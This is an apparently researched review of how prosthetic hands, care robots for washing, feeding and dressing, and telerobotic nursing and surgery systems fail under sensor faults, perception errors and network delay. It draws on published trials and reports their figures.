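Ordinary neural networks cope badly with a faulty electrode because their first layer mixes the signals from all the electrodes. In Tao and colleagues' tests on amputees, lift-off at two of the 12 electrodes cut such a network's accuracy from 65.6 to 33.2 per cent.

Their own network first turns each channel's window into a code of 64 numbers without using any other channel, so a fault on one electrode can't affect the other channels' codes.

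It then gives each channel a reliability score, α, between 0 and 1. The code alone isn't enough for this, because the network rescales every code to a standard size, which removes the difference between a very loud signal and a normal one. The score therefore also takes in four simple measurements of the raw window:

- its average energy
- the gap between its highest and lowest values
- the average jump from one sample to the next
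- the share of samples that are exactly zero, which exposes a dead wire

The simplest way to use the score is to multiply each code by α, which damps the bad channels. But damping also discards the information those electrodes would have contributed. Forearm muscles work in combination, and similar grips may differ only in the activity at one or two sites.

So the network also estimates the missing codes. It uses attention, a mechanism that learns which inputs to draw on, to rebuild each bad channel's code from the remaining good channels and from a motion sensor on the forearm. It combines the two versions like this:

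final code = α × measured code + γ × (1 − α) × rebuilt code

The network learns γ during training, and the value settled at about 0.6 for the recordings with 12 electrodes. A channel passes through almost unchanged when its α is near 1 and is mostly replaced by a scaled-down estimate when its α is near 0. The network then averages the codes of all the channels, adds the motion sensor's code and picks a gesture.

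The team trained the network to make these repairs by adding artificial faults to clean recordings. Because the recordings were clean to begin with, the team had the true code for every channel they spoiled, and they trained the network to rebuild codes close to the true ones.

The team tested it on 29 people from three public datasets: nine amputees with part of the forearm remaining, ten able-bodied people who wore the same type of electrodes, and ten who wore two consumer armbands. Each person had repeated every movement six times, and the team used four repetitions for training and two for testing. In the main tests, they corrupted a quarter or half of the channels with bursts of noise, electrode lift-off or a dead signal.

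With half the channels corrupted and 17 gestures to choose from, repair was 1.29 to 2.65 percentage points more accurate than damping alone, depending on the dataset and the fault. It helped all 29 people. The gain was larger with more gestures, reaching 3.65 to 4.15 points when the able-bodied armband wearers had 52 to choose from.

The results for the nine amputees put this gain in proportion:

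| Controller | Accuracy with all channels clean | Accuracy with lift-off on six of 12 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor only, no EMG | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary network, trained on clean signals | 65.6% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary network, trained with artificial faults | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| Separate channels, bad ones damped | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| Separate channels, bad ones damped and repaired | 74.9% | 70.0% |

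Keeping the channels separate and damping the bad ones gains about 9 points over an ordinary network trained on the same faults, and repair adds another 1.6 points. An ordinary network trained on clean signals does much worse than ignoring the muscle signals altogether.

The design also depends heavily on its motion sensor. When the team removed that sensor's signal, accuracy for the amputees fell to 45 per cent. Removing all 12 EMG channels lowered it only to 58 per cent. A hand built this way would need protection against a failed motion sensor as well as failed electrodes.

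These results come from recorded data with artificial faults, and nobody wore a hand that the network controlled. The reliability score separated good channels from bad ones almost perfectly, but this result is probably inflated because the tests used the same kinds of faults as the training. The team didn't test the score on slow drift from sweat or on shifted electrodes. They also left periods of rest out of the data, so the results can't show how often a loose electrode would move a hand that should be still, which is the error most likely to make the wearer spill a cup of tea. Even with clean signals, the network got about a quarter of the amputees' signal windows wrong.

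### Refusing to move

A simpler approach is to leave the hand idle when the signal is doubtful. The classifier produces a confidence value with each decision, and the software blocks any command whose confidence is below a threshold. *Robustness-enhanced Myoelectric Control with GAN-based Open-set Recognition* (2024) describes this method as confidence-based rejection.

Whether idling is safe depends on what the hand is doing. If the hand keeps its grip while idle, it won't drop a cup when the classifier is unsure about a segment of the muscle signal. But the same rule keeps the hand closed when the wearer is struggling to let go of a hot pan. Raising the confidence threshold prevents more wrong movements but also blocks more of the commands the wearer intended.

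Rejection also relies on the confidence value being low when the classifier is wrong. Most work on rejection has used signals from gestures the classifier was trained on, but a classifier can also assign high confidence to a signal unlike anything in its training data. The 2024 paper tries to recognise signals that belong to none of the known gestures, so that the software can block them. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial samples and another learns to tell them from real ones.

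Other safeguards make an error less harmful without blocking the command. *Toward attenuating the impact of arm positions* describes a velocity ramp, which slows the hand after every change of class. A misreading that lasts one or two windows then moves the fingers very little, though intended movements also start more slowly. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (2024) proposes that the user wake the system with a special gesture. This should suit a hand that is idle most of the day, but it wouldn't help someone who is already holding a cup.

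### Doing without calibration

Wearers usually recalibrate when an electrode shifts or the signal drifts. One of the nine people in the home trial recalibrated successfully 73 times over 41 days of wear. Hariri and colleagues asked whether a controller needs the user's own data at all.

Researchers trained six controllers on recordings from 306 people who were not participants and compared them with three calibrated for each participant. Sixteen able-bodied participants used all nine in random order, without knowing which was which. They used four hand and wrist gestures to steer a cursor to a target and keep it there for three quarters of a second. They had eight seconds per target and 36 targets per controller.

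The calibrated controllers did better than the calibration-free ones on recorded data, but not in live use. On recorded data, the best calibrated controller classified 90.6 per cent of windows correctly and the best calibration-free one 73.1 per cent. In live use, people reached 67 to 68 per cent of the targets with the calibrated controllers and 65 to 73 per cent with the calibration-free ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The calibration-free controllers also steered more directly. When the cursor overshot a target, it went 6 to 12 pixels too far with them and 19 to 21 pixels too far with the calibrated ones.

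The calibration-free controllers moved the cursor more slowly, but they kept their advantage in steering when the team compared movements at the same speed, so speed alone does not explain it. The team suspects that calibration ties a controller too closely to a few minutes of prompted contractions in a single posture, whereas a controller trained on hundreds of arms has to rely on features that stay stable when conditions change.

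If that's right, training on many people might also protect a hand against some kinds of signal degradation. The experiment didn't test this, since everyone completed it in one session with the armband in place and nobody loosened an electrode. Amputees' muscle signals can also differ greatly from those of the able-bodied people in the training data, so the team expects some personal adjustment will still be necessary.

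To make one of the six controllers safer, the team penalised a movement during rest four times as heavily as a missed command in training. People reached 71 per cent of targets with it, compared with 65 per cent for the basic version, and overshot less often. With only 16 participants, the improvement could be due to chance, but the penalty adds no computation at run time and could be combined with any of the other methods.

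Finger-by-finger control may be harder to achieve without calibration. In *Decoding High-Dimensional Finger Motion from EMG Using Riemannian Features and RNNs*, Colot, Simar and colleagues (2026) estimated 15 joint angles continuously instead of choosing from a list of gestures. Their average error was 9.8 degrees for people whose data had been used to train the model and 16.7 degrees for new users. These figures come from recordings, so they may exaggerate the benefit of calibration, as the cursor study's did.

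### Hands that see the object

One way to avoid EMG faults is to control the hand without EMG. In *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025) put a camera on the wrist of a commercial prosthetic hand. The fingers close around an object when the wearer moves the hand near it, and open when the wearer lowers the object to a table.

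The team trained the controller on 140 demonstrations in which one able-bodied person handled seven objects, controlling the prosthetic fingers by moving the other hand. The controller takes in the camera image, the positions of the finger joints and readings from 30 force sensors in the fingertips. Nine other able-bodied people and one man with a limb difference then tried it on 25 objects. About 90 per cent of trials succeeded from first reach to release.

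In 152 of the 238 failures, the grip was unstable and the object slipped after the hand had grasped it. In another 52, the hand failed to open. The team attributed only ten failures to the user. The heaviest object, a 435-gram bottle of mustard, was probably lighter than a full mug of tea.

This design can also fail in a way that an ordinary EMG hand doesn't. The software infers what the wearer wants from the scene, and it can be wrong even when every sensor is working. Because it treats closeness to a surface as a wish to let go, the hand may release a glass that the wearer is only passing low over a table, and it may not open in mid-air when the wearer wants to drop a letter into a box. Shi and colleagues planned to add a manual override but hadn't yet built one.

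*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2026) describes a way for the wearer to decide when to trigger shared-autonomous control. Software detects a deliberate movement from rapid swings in acceleration, measured by an inertial sensor strapped to the arm or shoulder. Fourteen able-bodied people and one man with a limb difference tried a wrist shake, a shoulder shrug and a flap of the elbow. The elbow flap worked 95 per cent of the time, and ten of the 15 participants liked it best.

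Twelve of them then compared three ways of sharing control. In the hybrid version, the hand grasps on its own but opens only when the wearer flaps an elbow. Before it hands over control, the software checks that the grip is secure by looking for fingertip force that rises rapidly and then levels off.

| Mode | Successful grasps | Successful releases | Feeling of control (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
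| Hand grasps and releases on its own | 93% | 78% | 2.3 |
| Hand grasps, wearer triggers release | 91% | 96% | 3.3 |
| Wearer triggers both | 95% | 96% | 4.2 |

The trigger fixed most of the failed releases, and the differences in grasping were small enough to be chance. It also works without electrodes, so sweat and lift-off don't affect it. But the fully automatic hand and the hybrid tied for daily use, with 4.5 votes each out of 12 after the team split undecided votes, and the fully manual mode got three. Many wearers may accept a less reliable hand if it takes less effort.

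The experiment counted gestures that the software missed, but not ordinary movements that it misclassified as gestures. Because the elbow flap opens a closed hand, someone who jerks an elbow while squeezing through a crowd could drop what they are carrying. Measuring this risk would require recording people through normal days, with the trigger switched on and no instruction to use it.

### Accuracy, function and abandonment

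Hargrove's trial of prostheses used at home gives another reason to distrust accuracy on recorded data. Its nine users had amputations above the elbow, and surgeons had rerouted the nerves of the missing hand into other muscles to provide clearer signals. After at least six weeks at home, the users' average classification error had dropped from 13.4 to 8.3 per cent, and they did significantly better on two of four physical tests than before.

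Yet classification error poorly predicted how well people could use the arm. It correlated with results on only one of five physical tests, a test of moving clothespins. The time people took to match postures with a virtual arm correlated strongly with results on the other four. With only nine people and so many comparisons, some of these correlations may be due to chance, but they are consistent with the cursor experiment, in which offline accuracy didn't predict how many targets people reached. *The Need to Work Arm in Arm* likewise reports that people may complete up to 30 per cent fewer tasks than a high classification accuracy would suggest.

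The likely reason is that a wearer sees the hand start to go wrong and corrects it, which a recording can't capture. These corrections can make the hand work better in use than recordings suggest. *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* describes a randomised home trial in which seven of eight users preferred pattern recognition to conventional control, despite its known sensitivity to electrode and arm position. For the same reason, the 1.29 to 2.65 points that Tao and colleagues gained might make a noticeable difference to a wearer or none at all, and only a test with people wearing the hand can show which.

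Many people give up on their prostheses. Hariri and colleagues cite a survey covering 25 years in which about 23 per cent of people rejected electric arms and 26 per cent rejected body-powered ones. In a more recent group they cite, 44 per cent rejected their devices. The reasons included difficulty of control and the burden of training. *Unravelling Influence Factors in Pattern Recognition Myoelectric Control Systems* finds no significant fall in abandonment since 2007 and reports that users complain most about discomfort and limited function. Better handling of bad electrodes could make a hand more dependable but would not make the socket more comfortable.

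## How does a care robot fail when it cannot see or feel properly?

Someone wearing a prosthetic hand can often see it start to go wrong and correct it, but a patient being washed by a robot usually can't, so the robot's own sensors have to catch the mistake. For example, to wash the forearm of a person in bed, a camera records the scene, software estimates from the image where the body is, a planner works out a path for the robot's arm, and the sponge touches the skin. An error at one step carries over into the next.

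### From the picture to the body

Bedding is the most obvious obstacle because it almost always covers a person in bed, as *Robust Body Exposure (RoBE)* (Puthuveetil, Wald and colleagues, 2023) notes. The paper's robot predicts how the cloth will move and uncovers one limb without exposing the rest of the body, which it managed with 12 volunteers. But the method needs the person's shape and pose beforehand, and the blanket hides both. Heat cameras, pressure maps and depth cameras can help locate a body under a blanket, and *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (Yazıcı, Colantonio and Ekenel, 2024) reviews systems that use them.

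If the software misses a limb, the planner may treat that space as free and move the arm into the person. In an experiment in *Multimodal Active Measurement for Human Mesh Recovery in Close Proximity* (2023), a blanket covered a person's lower body, and the robot's leg detector discarded every shape under it as too wide to be a leg. A touch sensor on the robot detected the surface that the leg detector had missed. Touch sensing works under a blanket and in the dark, but it requires contact, so the first contact has to be gentle.

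The robot can also block its own view. *Real-Time Arm Posture Estimation for Robot-Aided Physiotherapy via RGB-D--Robot Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes a robot that holds a patient's hand or arm, which the patient's body or the robot's links can hide from a single camera. The system combines the camera image with the position of the robot's arm, which shows where the patient's hand is even when the camera's view is blocked. The elbow is harder to locate because it can be in many positions while the hand stays in one place. A washing robot that misjudges the elbow's position by a few centimetres may press on the bone instead of gliding past it.

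Pose estimates tend to get worse as the robot gets closer to a person, which is when they matter most. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a controller for humanoid robots that works directly from depth images. Replacing those images with a standard pose estimate cut its score for reproducing the intended contacts in handshakes from 78.6 to 8.2 per cent. In a hug, the other person's torso fills the picture at the moment of contact. A wrist camera just above a patient's forearm has much the same problem.

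Depth cameras work poorly on glass and polished metal. They rely on light scattered back from a surface, but a drinking glass lets most of the light through and a chrome bed rail reflects it elsewhere. Either object can appear as a hole in the depth image or at the wrong distance. The robot's arm may then hit the rail, or its gripper may close in the wrong place and knock the glass over.

### From the path to the skin

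A robot can miss its target if its camera is out of alignment. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that transport damaged a screw hole in the robot's camera mount and tilted the camera slightly. The sideways error is roughly the distance multiplied by the tilt in radians. The distance from camera to plate varied by about 10 centimetres between meals, so even a tilt of 0.05 radians (3 degrees) could put the fork 5 millimetres off, enough to make food roll away. For a face 40 centimetres from the camera, the same tilt would put the fork 2 centimetres off, near the corner of the mouth.

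The path is also correct only if the person stays where the camera found them. The feeding robot in *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver et al., 2025) normally locates the head once and then moves to a set distance from the mouth. If the person turns to answer a nurse while the arm is moving, the fork still goes toward the mouth's earlier position. The robot tracks the head continuously only when it puts food inside the mouth.

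According to *Dressing in Motion* (2026), dressing robots have mostly relied on the same assumption, partly because it makes the arm's position under the cloth easier to infer. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* that a small change in elbow angle can snag the garment in a way the camera cannot detect. They added force readings to the controller's input. In simulation, a controller retrained on vision alone covered an average of 44 per cent of the upper arm with the sleeve, and one retrained on vision and force covered 64 per cent.

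They then tested it in a laboratory on 12 people aged 21 to 39, who moved their arms on purpose. Over 168 trials, the sleeve covered 85 per cent of the arm on average. The robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons, but its software chose a new movement only about once a second. A muscle spasm can pull the sleeve tight in much less time than that. The robot arm's low-level control is springy, which absorbs some of the pull.

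Force readings can also be wrong. Hao's robot estimated force from the torques at its joints. The readings were noisy, so the team smoothed them, which delays the detection of a real jolt. Dedicated force sensors are usually more accurate, but their zero point can drift as they warm up. Nanavati's robot halts at 1 newton when it approaches the face. If its sensor drifted by 0.8 newtons, the robot would halt at an actual force of either 0.2 newtons, which would make it stop repeatedly for no reason, or 1.8 newtons, almost twice what its designers intended.

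### Why a body is harder to handle than a box

In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why a care robot can't treat a person like a box, which is rigid and only has to end up in the right place. Flesh gives way under the sponge and joints turn when the robot pushes, so washing an arm also moves it and can push a joint towards the end of its range. In their simulated bathing tests, one controller completed 72.9 per cent of trials, but only 56.4 per cent without touching the wrong region or pressing too hard.

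That controller took one picture at the start and never updated the position of its target. *Manip4Care* (2025) criticises many assistive robots for a related shortcut. They keep the patient's limb in a fixed posture, although washing and dressing often require lifting or turning it. If a robot lifts a patient's arm and loses its grip, the arm drops and may hit the bed rail.

The acceptable force depends on where the robot presses. The bathing benchmark uses published figures that put the onset of pain at about 100 newtons on the forearm muscles and 60 on the abdominal muscles. The team allowed 35 per cent of these, or 35 and 21 newtons. A pose error can therefore make the robot apply the wrong limit as well as touch the wrong place. Comfort also depends on where the robot touches. *PrioriTouch* (2025) asked 98 people, many with limited mobility or disabilities, to rate how they would feel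 about a robot touching each of 37 body regions. It used the answers to help rank which contacts to relieve first when several exceed their limits.

Pain thresholds are a poor guide to safe contact force for a patient who can't feel pain. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not notice the robot's wrist resting on their hip, and even a modest force can injure thin skin if it lasts long enough. A limit on peak force doesn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict how long the pressure lasts.

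A patient who notices a problem may still be too weak to pull away, or unable to tell the robot to stop. In the study by Nanavati and colleagues, people who controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't use those controls while talking or chewing. One user of the Jenamani team's robot couldn't check its screen while a utensil was at the mouth, and suggested a small display on the gripper or a way to ask aloud what to do next. These aids help only if the patient can see or speak at the time.

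### Rules that depend on the situation

A robot holding a kitchen knife needs different rules near a person from one holding a sponge, and the direction of the blade matters too. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes E²-CARE, a system published by a Cornell University team in June 2026 that sets such rules case by case.

The system first builds a scene graph, a map that records the rooms, objects, people and parts of the robot, and how they relate in space. A planner then chooses a sequence of ready-made skills, and the system attaches limits to each skill. Engineers write the hard limits in advance. In the team's knife example, the robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from any person. A language model proposes soft limits, which the robot may break when it has to, such as not blocking the patient's view of the television.

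A filter then checks every movement command against the limits. For a minimum distance, it calculates a margin, h:

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The filter allows h to shrink only at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The simplest α multiplies h by a constant. Suppose the constant is 2 per second (a made-up figure) and the minimum distance is 10 centimetres. An arm 30 centimetres from the patient can approach at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 15 centimetres, its limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at 10 centimetres it has to stop.

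Among the commands that respect the hard limits, the filter picks the one that minimises

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

Here u_cmd is the set of joint speeds that the skill commands, u is the set that the robot will use, and sᵢ measures how far the filter relaxes soft limit i. The filter changes the movement as little as it can.

All of this depends on the measured distance. If the camera places a patient's hand 5 centimetres further away than it is, the arm can come within 5 centimetres of the hand while its software reports that every limit holds. A hand that the software never detects gets no protection. The team acknowledges that its guarantee covers only the controller and the safety of the whole system depends on perception.

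The team tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The main measure was the share of time during which the robot kept within all its limits at once. These are some of the results for one arm, the Kinova Gen3:

| Task | With perfect perception | Full system | Without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
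| Cooking near the patient | 100% | 92.0% | 45.8% |
| Combing the hair of someone who is talking | 95.7% | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| Washing someone on a bathtub chair | 83.1% | 75.2% | 33.6% |
| Washing someone in bed | 73.5% | 65.9% | 41.6% |

The limits clearly help, but in bed washing the robot still broke at least one of them about a third of the time. The range of 82.8 to 96.1 per cent given in the paper's text for the full system leaves out both washing tasks. Perfect perception would add only 7.6 percentage points, so better cameras wouldn't solve most of the problem. The more likely cause is that an arm has little room to reach around a body lying in bed. Some of the broken limits may have concerned courtesy, so the one-third figure isn't a rate of dangerous events.

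How well the robot performs also depends on its arm. In a comparison of five arms, the Kinova Gen3 completed about 87 per cent of tasks. Two arms with a more limited range of movement completed about 75 per cent and stayed within their limits only about 55 per cent of the time.

For the trials with people, the team used a Kinova Gen3 and a Franka Panda, each with one camera on its wrist and a second aimed at the scene. When the task required contact, such as putting food in a mouth, the robot switched to a softer controller guided by force readings. The team also set force thresholds that triggered an emergency stop but didn't give their values in newtons, so it is hard to judge how well the thresholds would protect a frail patient.

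Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario and rated how safe they felt, how appropriately the robot behaved and how satisfied they were. At a shared meal, both arms scored significantly higher with the limits than without, and the largest gain was in appropriateness. In the cooking trials, the Kinova arm cut and peeled food using skills that a vision-language-action model had learned from 300 demonstrations. When someone approached, the robot turned the blade away and backed off, and participants rated the robot highly.

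For safety, the team left the version without limits out of the trials with sharp tools. That was the right decision, but it leaves no real-world comparison for the task in which the limits matter most. A blunt dummy knife would have made one possible. The team also didn't test washing, the weakest task in simulation, with people. The ratings measure how safe the participants felt, which may differ from how safe they were.

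The reported reaction times also leave out part of the delay before the robot stops. The software takes about 4 milliseconds to detect a person, and the filter takes a fraction of a millisecond. But a camera running at the common rate of 30 frames per second delivers a new picture only every 33 milliseconds, and the arm then needs time to brake. The system takes more than a second to build the full scene graph and does so only once per skill, so it may not detect a blanket that slips halfway through.

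### What happens in people's homes

Researchers have tested feeding robots outside the laboratory with the people who need them, but they seem to have done little such testing of washing and dressing robots. For example, none of the eight participants in the bed-washing trial in *PrioriTouch* had a visible mobility limitation.

In a study by Nanavati and colleagues, six people with motor impairments each used a feeding robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them had helped to design the robot. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts. Once it had the food, it nearly always stopped where the person could eat it. Users solved 47 problems themselves through an app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for instance to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart the software.

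The co-designer, who has quadriplegia, then used the robot at home for five days. He fed himself all ten meals, but the lighting was harder to deal with than on campus. Reflections from his forehead made the software detect faces in the wrong place until a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some light, detection was so unreliable that he didn't want the robot to approach his eyes on its own. He steered the fork himself and worked out a resting position from which he could bring it to his mouth by turning just one of the robot's joints. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80 per cent of the bites without his help.

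Jenamani and colleagues tested their robot over six meals with two people, both co-authors, in their own homes. The researchers intervened 18 times, but only twice because one of the robot's skills failed. Seven interventions were due to a recurring network fault, and four were due to a damaged marker on a mug's handle. The robot's camera needed that marker to find the mug.

The robot made other perception errors, but the users worked around them. When poor light hid food from the software, they pointed to it on a picture of the plate. One woman had to lean forward to drink, and the software mistook this for the nod that meant she had finished, so the robot moved the cup away too soon. She switched to a button. Sometimes the robot did not detect that a bite had failed to reach the user's mouth, and the arm went back to the plate with food still on the fork. The users then told it to skewer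 an empty patch of plate so that it would keep the food and try again.

These fixes depend on an alert user who understands the robot. A patient with dementia is unlikely to think of the empty patch of plate. The designers also added protections that don't need the user's help. The software accepts a face only within the zone where the user's head should be, so that the robot doesn't try to feed a caregiver standing behind the wheelchair. The utensil has a weak point that snaps under too much force.

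A fix for one error can make another more likely. The robot in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to predict when someone is ready for a bite. In an early phase, people opened their mouths before the fork had arrived, which made the robot stop. For the home trial with two people with motor impairments, the team had the robot finish the movement once the fork was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the false stops, but if someone starts to cough in those last 5 centimetres, the prediction from the sensors can no longer stop the fork.

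*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these home trials, a twelve-day study of a mobile manipulator with a 39-year-old man who has no movement or sensation below his injury. He controlled the robot with muscle signals from both forearms, recorded by electrodes sewn into sleeves. He used it to drink from a cup, open doors and wipe his face, among other tasks. Each task took between two and thirteen minutes.

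The robot's software once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which contributed to a delay of about a minute and a quarter. The user learned to give fuller descriptions, such as "cup with lid". A laser scanner slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but no software checked the arm for collisions, so he had to watch it through its cameras while a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot. Because he can't feel most of his body, he might not notice if the arm pressed on him outside the cameras' view. The robot's light weight reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

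### Cameras where people undress

Better sensing usually means more cameras, but care robots work where people least want to be filmed. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study that asked medical staff and caregivers about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and thought the robot should stop filming if asked. The caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job, even if it somewhat compromised dignity and autonomy. Both concerns are reasonable, because filming someone in the bathroom is intrusive, but a fall behind a locked door can go unnoticed for hours.

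That robot's developers chose to analyse the movement of the person's joints instead of storing the pictures. This limits what a data leak could reveal, but the robot still has a camera, and the person has to trust that it stores no pictures. Yazıcı and colleagues report that some systems for beds use heat, depth or pressure data instead of colour images.

A laser scanner records even less, because it measures only distances, usually at a single height. It can show that something the size of a person is lying on the bathroom floor without recording a face or a naked body. But it can't tell an elbow from a knee, and mirrors and glass shower screens can give it false readings. It would suit a robot that drives around a bathroom or raises an alarm, but not one that has to wash someone.

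Discarding the pictures also makes accidents harder to investigate. If a robot bruises a patient and has kept only an estimate of where the joints were, nobody can check that estimate against what the camera recorded. One compromise would be to hold the last minute of pictures temporarily, in encrypted form, and save them only if the robot measures an unexpected force, but this would miss pressure injuries that develop slowly under forces that never exceed a limit.

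## What does operating at a distance add to the risk?

A person who controls a robot remotely can correct many of the perception errors it would make on its own. But the operator sees only what the cameras show, sends commands over a network that can slow down or fail, and can't reach out to steady the patient.

Remote control has several uses in medicine. A nurse can drive a robot around an isolation room instead of going in. A sonographer can examine someone hundreds of kilometres away with a probe on a robotic arm. A prosthetist can adjust an artificial limb over the internet, which raises different problems because the limb's own software keeps running the motors.

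### A nursing robot for isolation rooms

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, nurses risked infection every time they put on or took off protective clothing. *Development of a Tele-Nursing Mobile Manipulator for Remote Care-giving in Quarantine Areas*, by Li, Moran and colleagues, describes a robot meant to reduce that risk. TRINA (Tele-Robotic Intelligent Nursing Assistant) was a two-armed mobile manipulator that stood 1.7 metres tall, weighed about 140 kilograms and was built from parts costing less than $75,000.

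The team picked 26 common tasks, which they estimated covered a fifth of nursing work, and divided them into 71 steps. An expert operator tried each step in a simulated hospital room, usually three times, and completed 52 at least once. TRINA could serve a tray of food, push a cart, hand over a blood pressure cuff and lift a manikin's arm. It couldn't open sterile packaging, fill a syringe or plug in an IV tube.

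The robot was also about 95 times slower than a nurse in protective clothing. It took nearly 26 minutes to push a patient transfer bed, which is too slow for anything urgent.

Some of the difficulty came from making the robot safe to touch. Its springy joints and soft fingers left a positioning error of about a centimetre, too much for pressing small buttons. Stiffer hardware would be more precise, but the team acknowledges it would also be more dangerous to patients.

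### What is in use or on trial

Adams, Burbridge and colleagues, in *A Telerobotic Ultrasound Clinic Model of Ultrasound Service Delivery*, report 87 robotic ultrasound examinations in three remote communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, between 2018 and 2021. A sonographer more than 500 kilometres away tilted and turned a dummy probe, and a small robotic arm copied the movement on the patient. An assistant at the bedside held the arm's frame, moved it across the body and kept the probe pressed to the skin.

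Radiologists could make a diagnosis from 63 of the 87 examinations, though they had reservations about 20 of those. The sonographers noticed a lag in 11 examinations and intermittently lost control of the probe in two. Seven of the 12 detailed scans in the second trimester of pregnancy were inadequate, so the team stopped offering them.

The best evidence on remotely controlling a machine that acts on patients comes from surgery. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 patients in China to a surgeon in another city or one in the same hospital. All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. But 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of around 9 per cent.

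In October 2026 a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient 35 miles away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes this as the first such operation between two US hospitals and as part of a study that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised. A qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient.

Robots that do a nurse's work remotely seem to be further behind. The ALTER-EGO trial in Milan is one of the few on a working ward. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a robot that combined autonomy with remote control to transfer a patient, but only in demonstrations at a trade exhibition. In *Humanoids in Hospitals* (Atar, Liang and colleagues, 2025), operators without clinical training controlled a humanoid through seven medical procedures on manikins. The robot squeezed a ventilation bag more regularly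 than three people did, but it was too weak to hold a mouth open for a breathing tube, which takes about 44 newtons, and its vibrations partly masked the sounds in a stethoscope.

### What the operator can't see

TRINA's operators had trouble deciding which camera to watch. The wrist cameras were especially confusing because their picture turned with the hand, so operators had to work out which way was left. With no sense of touch, operators also struggled to tell when the gripper had made contact, and they lost track of obstacles around the base and of the robot's power cable.

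Automating some of the operator's work helps. In *A Shared Autonomous Nursing Robot Assistant with Dynamic Workspace*, Boguslavskii, Zhong and colleagues had eight people control a simulated nursing robot with and without automatic help, such as with grasping objects and aiming the camera. The help made five of eight tasks significantly faster and lowered the mental workload in all of them. Participants still complained that the view was narrow and lacked depth.

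On the physical robot, the gripper moves slightly towards an object before grasping it, so that the operator can approve the choice or steer elsewhere. If nothing is close enough to grasp, the gripper shakes. These movements let the operator catch a wrong guess before the robot acts on it, if the operator is watching.

Li and colleagues list one person running several robots as a possible benefit of remote nursing. That would be hard with a robot as demanding to operate as TRINA. More automation would free the operator's attention most of the time, but two robots may need help at the same moment, and the operator would then have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene quickly.

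### What delay does to a moving arm

By the time a picture reaches the operator, it is already out of date, and the correction takes time to travel back. In the meantime, the arm keeps moving:

distance moved = speed × round-trip delay

If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and the signal's round trip takes 300 milliseconds, the arm travels 7.5 centimetres before a correction arrives. The operator's reaction time of about 200 milliseconds adds another 5 centimetres, and braking adds more.

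Good networks have much shorter delays than this:

| Link | Reported delay | Distance moved at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, two hospitals 5 km apart | 12 ms | 0.3 cm |
| Beijing to Urumqi, about 2,800 km | 47.5 ms | 1.2 cm |
| Asia to the Middle East, 28,000 km there and back | 164 ms | 4.1 cm |
| The example above | 300 ms | 7.5 cm |

The first row comes from Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, the second from the Chinese trial, and the third from *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (2025). Better equipment could hardly shorten the third delay, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second and so takes at least 140 milliseconds to cover 28,000 kilometres.

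Cameras, video compression and screens add delay on top of any caused by distance. *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations* (Antolin, Roson and colleagues, 2025) gives the delay of its 5G system only as under 200 milliseconds. Both stations were in the same hospital department in Barcelona, so distance would not explain a delay close to that figure. High bandwidth doesn't guarantee a quick response. The Saskatchewan clinics had well over the bandwidth that their system needed, but sonographers still noticed a lag.

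An operator can compensate for the delay by moving the arm slowly, or in short steps with a pause after each for the picture to catch up. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the arm would have to move slower than about 3 centimetres per second to travel no more than a centimetre during the delay. This is safer, but it further slows a machine that is already slow.

Operators find it harder to compensate for a delay that varies (jitter), because they can't get used to it. In simulated surgery, Artifon, Otoch and colleagues found more delay and jitter on a private 5G network than on wired connections, though participants still completed their tasks (*Feasibility of robotic telesurgery over wired and private 5 G networks*).

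Networks also lose packets, the small bundles of data that carry commands and pictures. The effect of a lost command depends on how the software fills the gap. If the commands are speeds and the robot repeats the last one, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 5 centimetres during a 200-millisecond gap with nobody in control. If the commands are positions, the arm stops at the last one, but it may jump when the connection returns because the operator's hand has moved.

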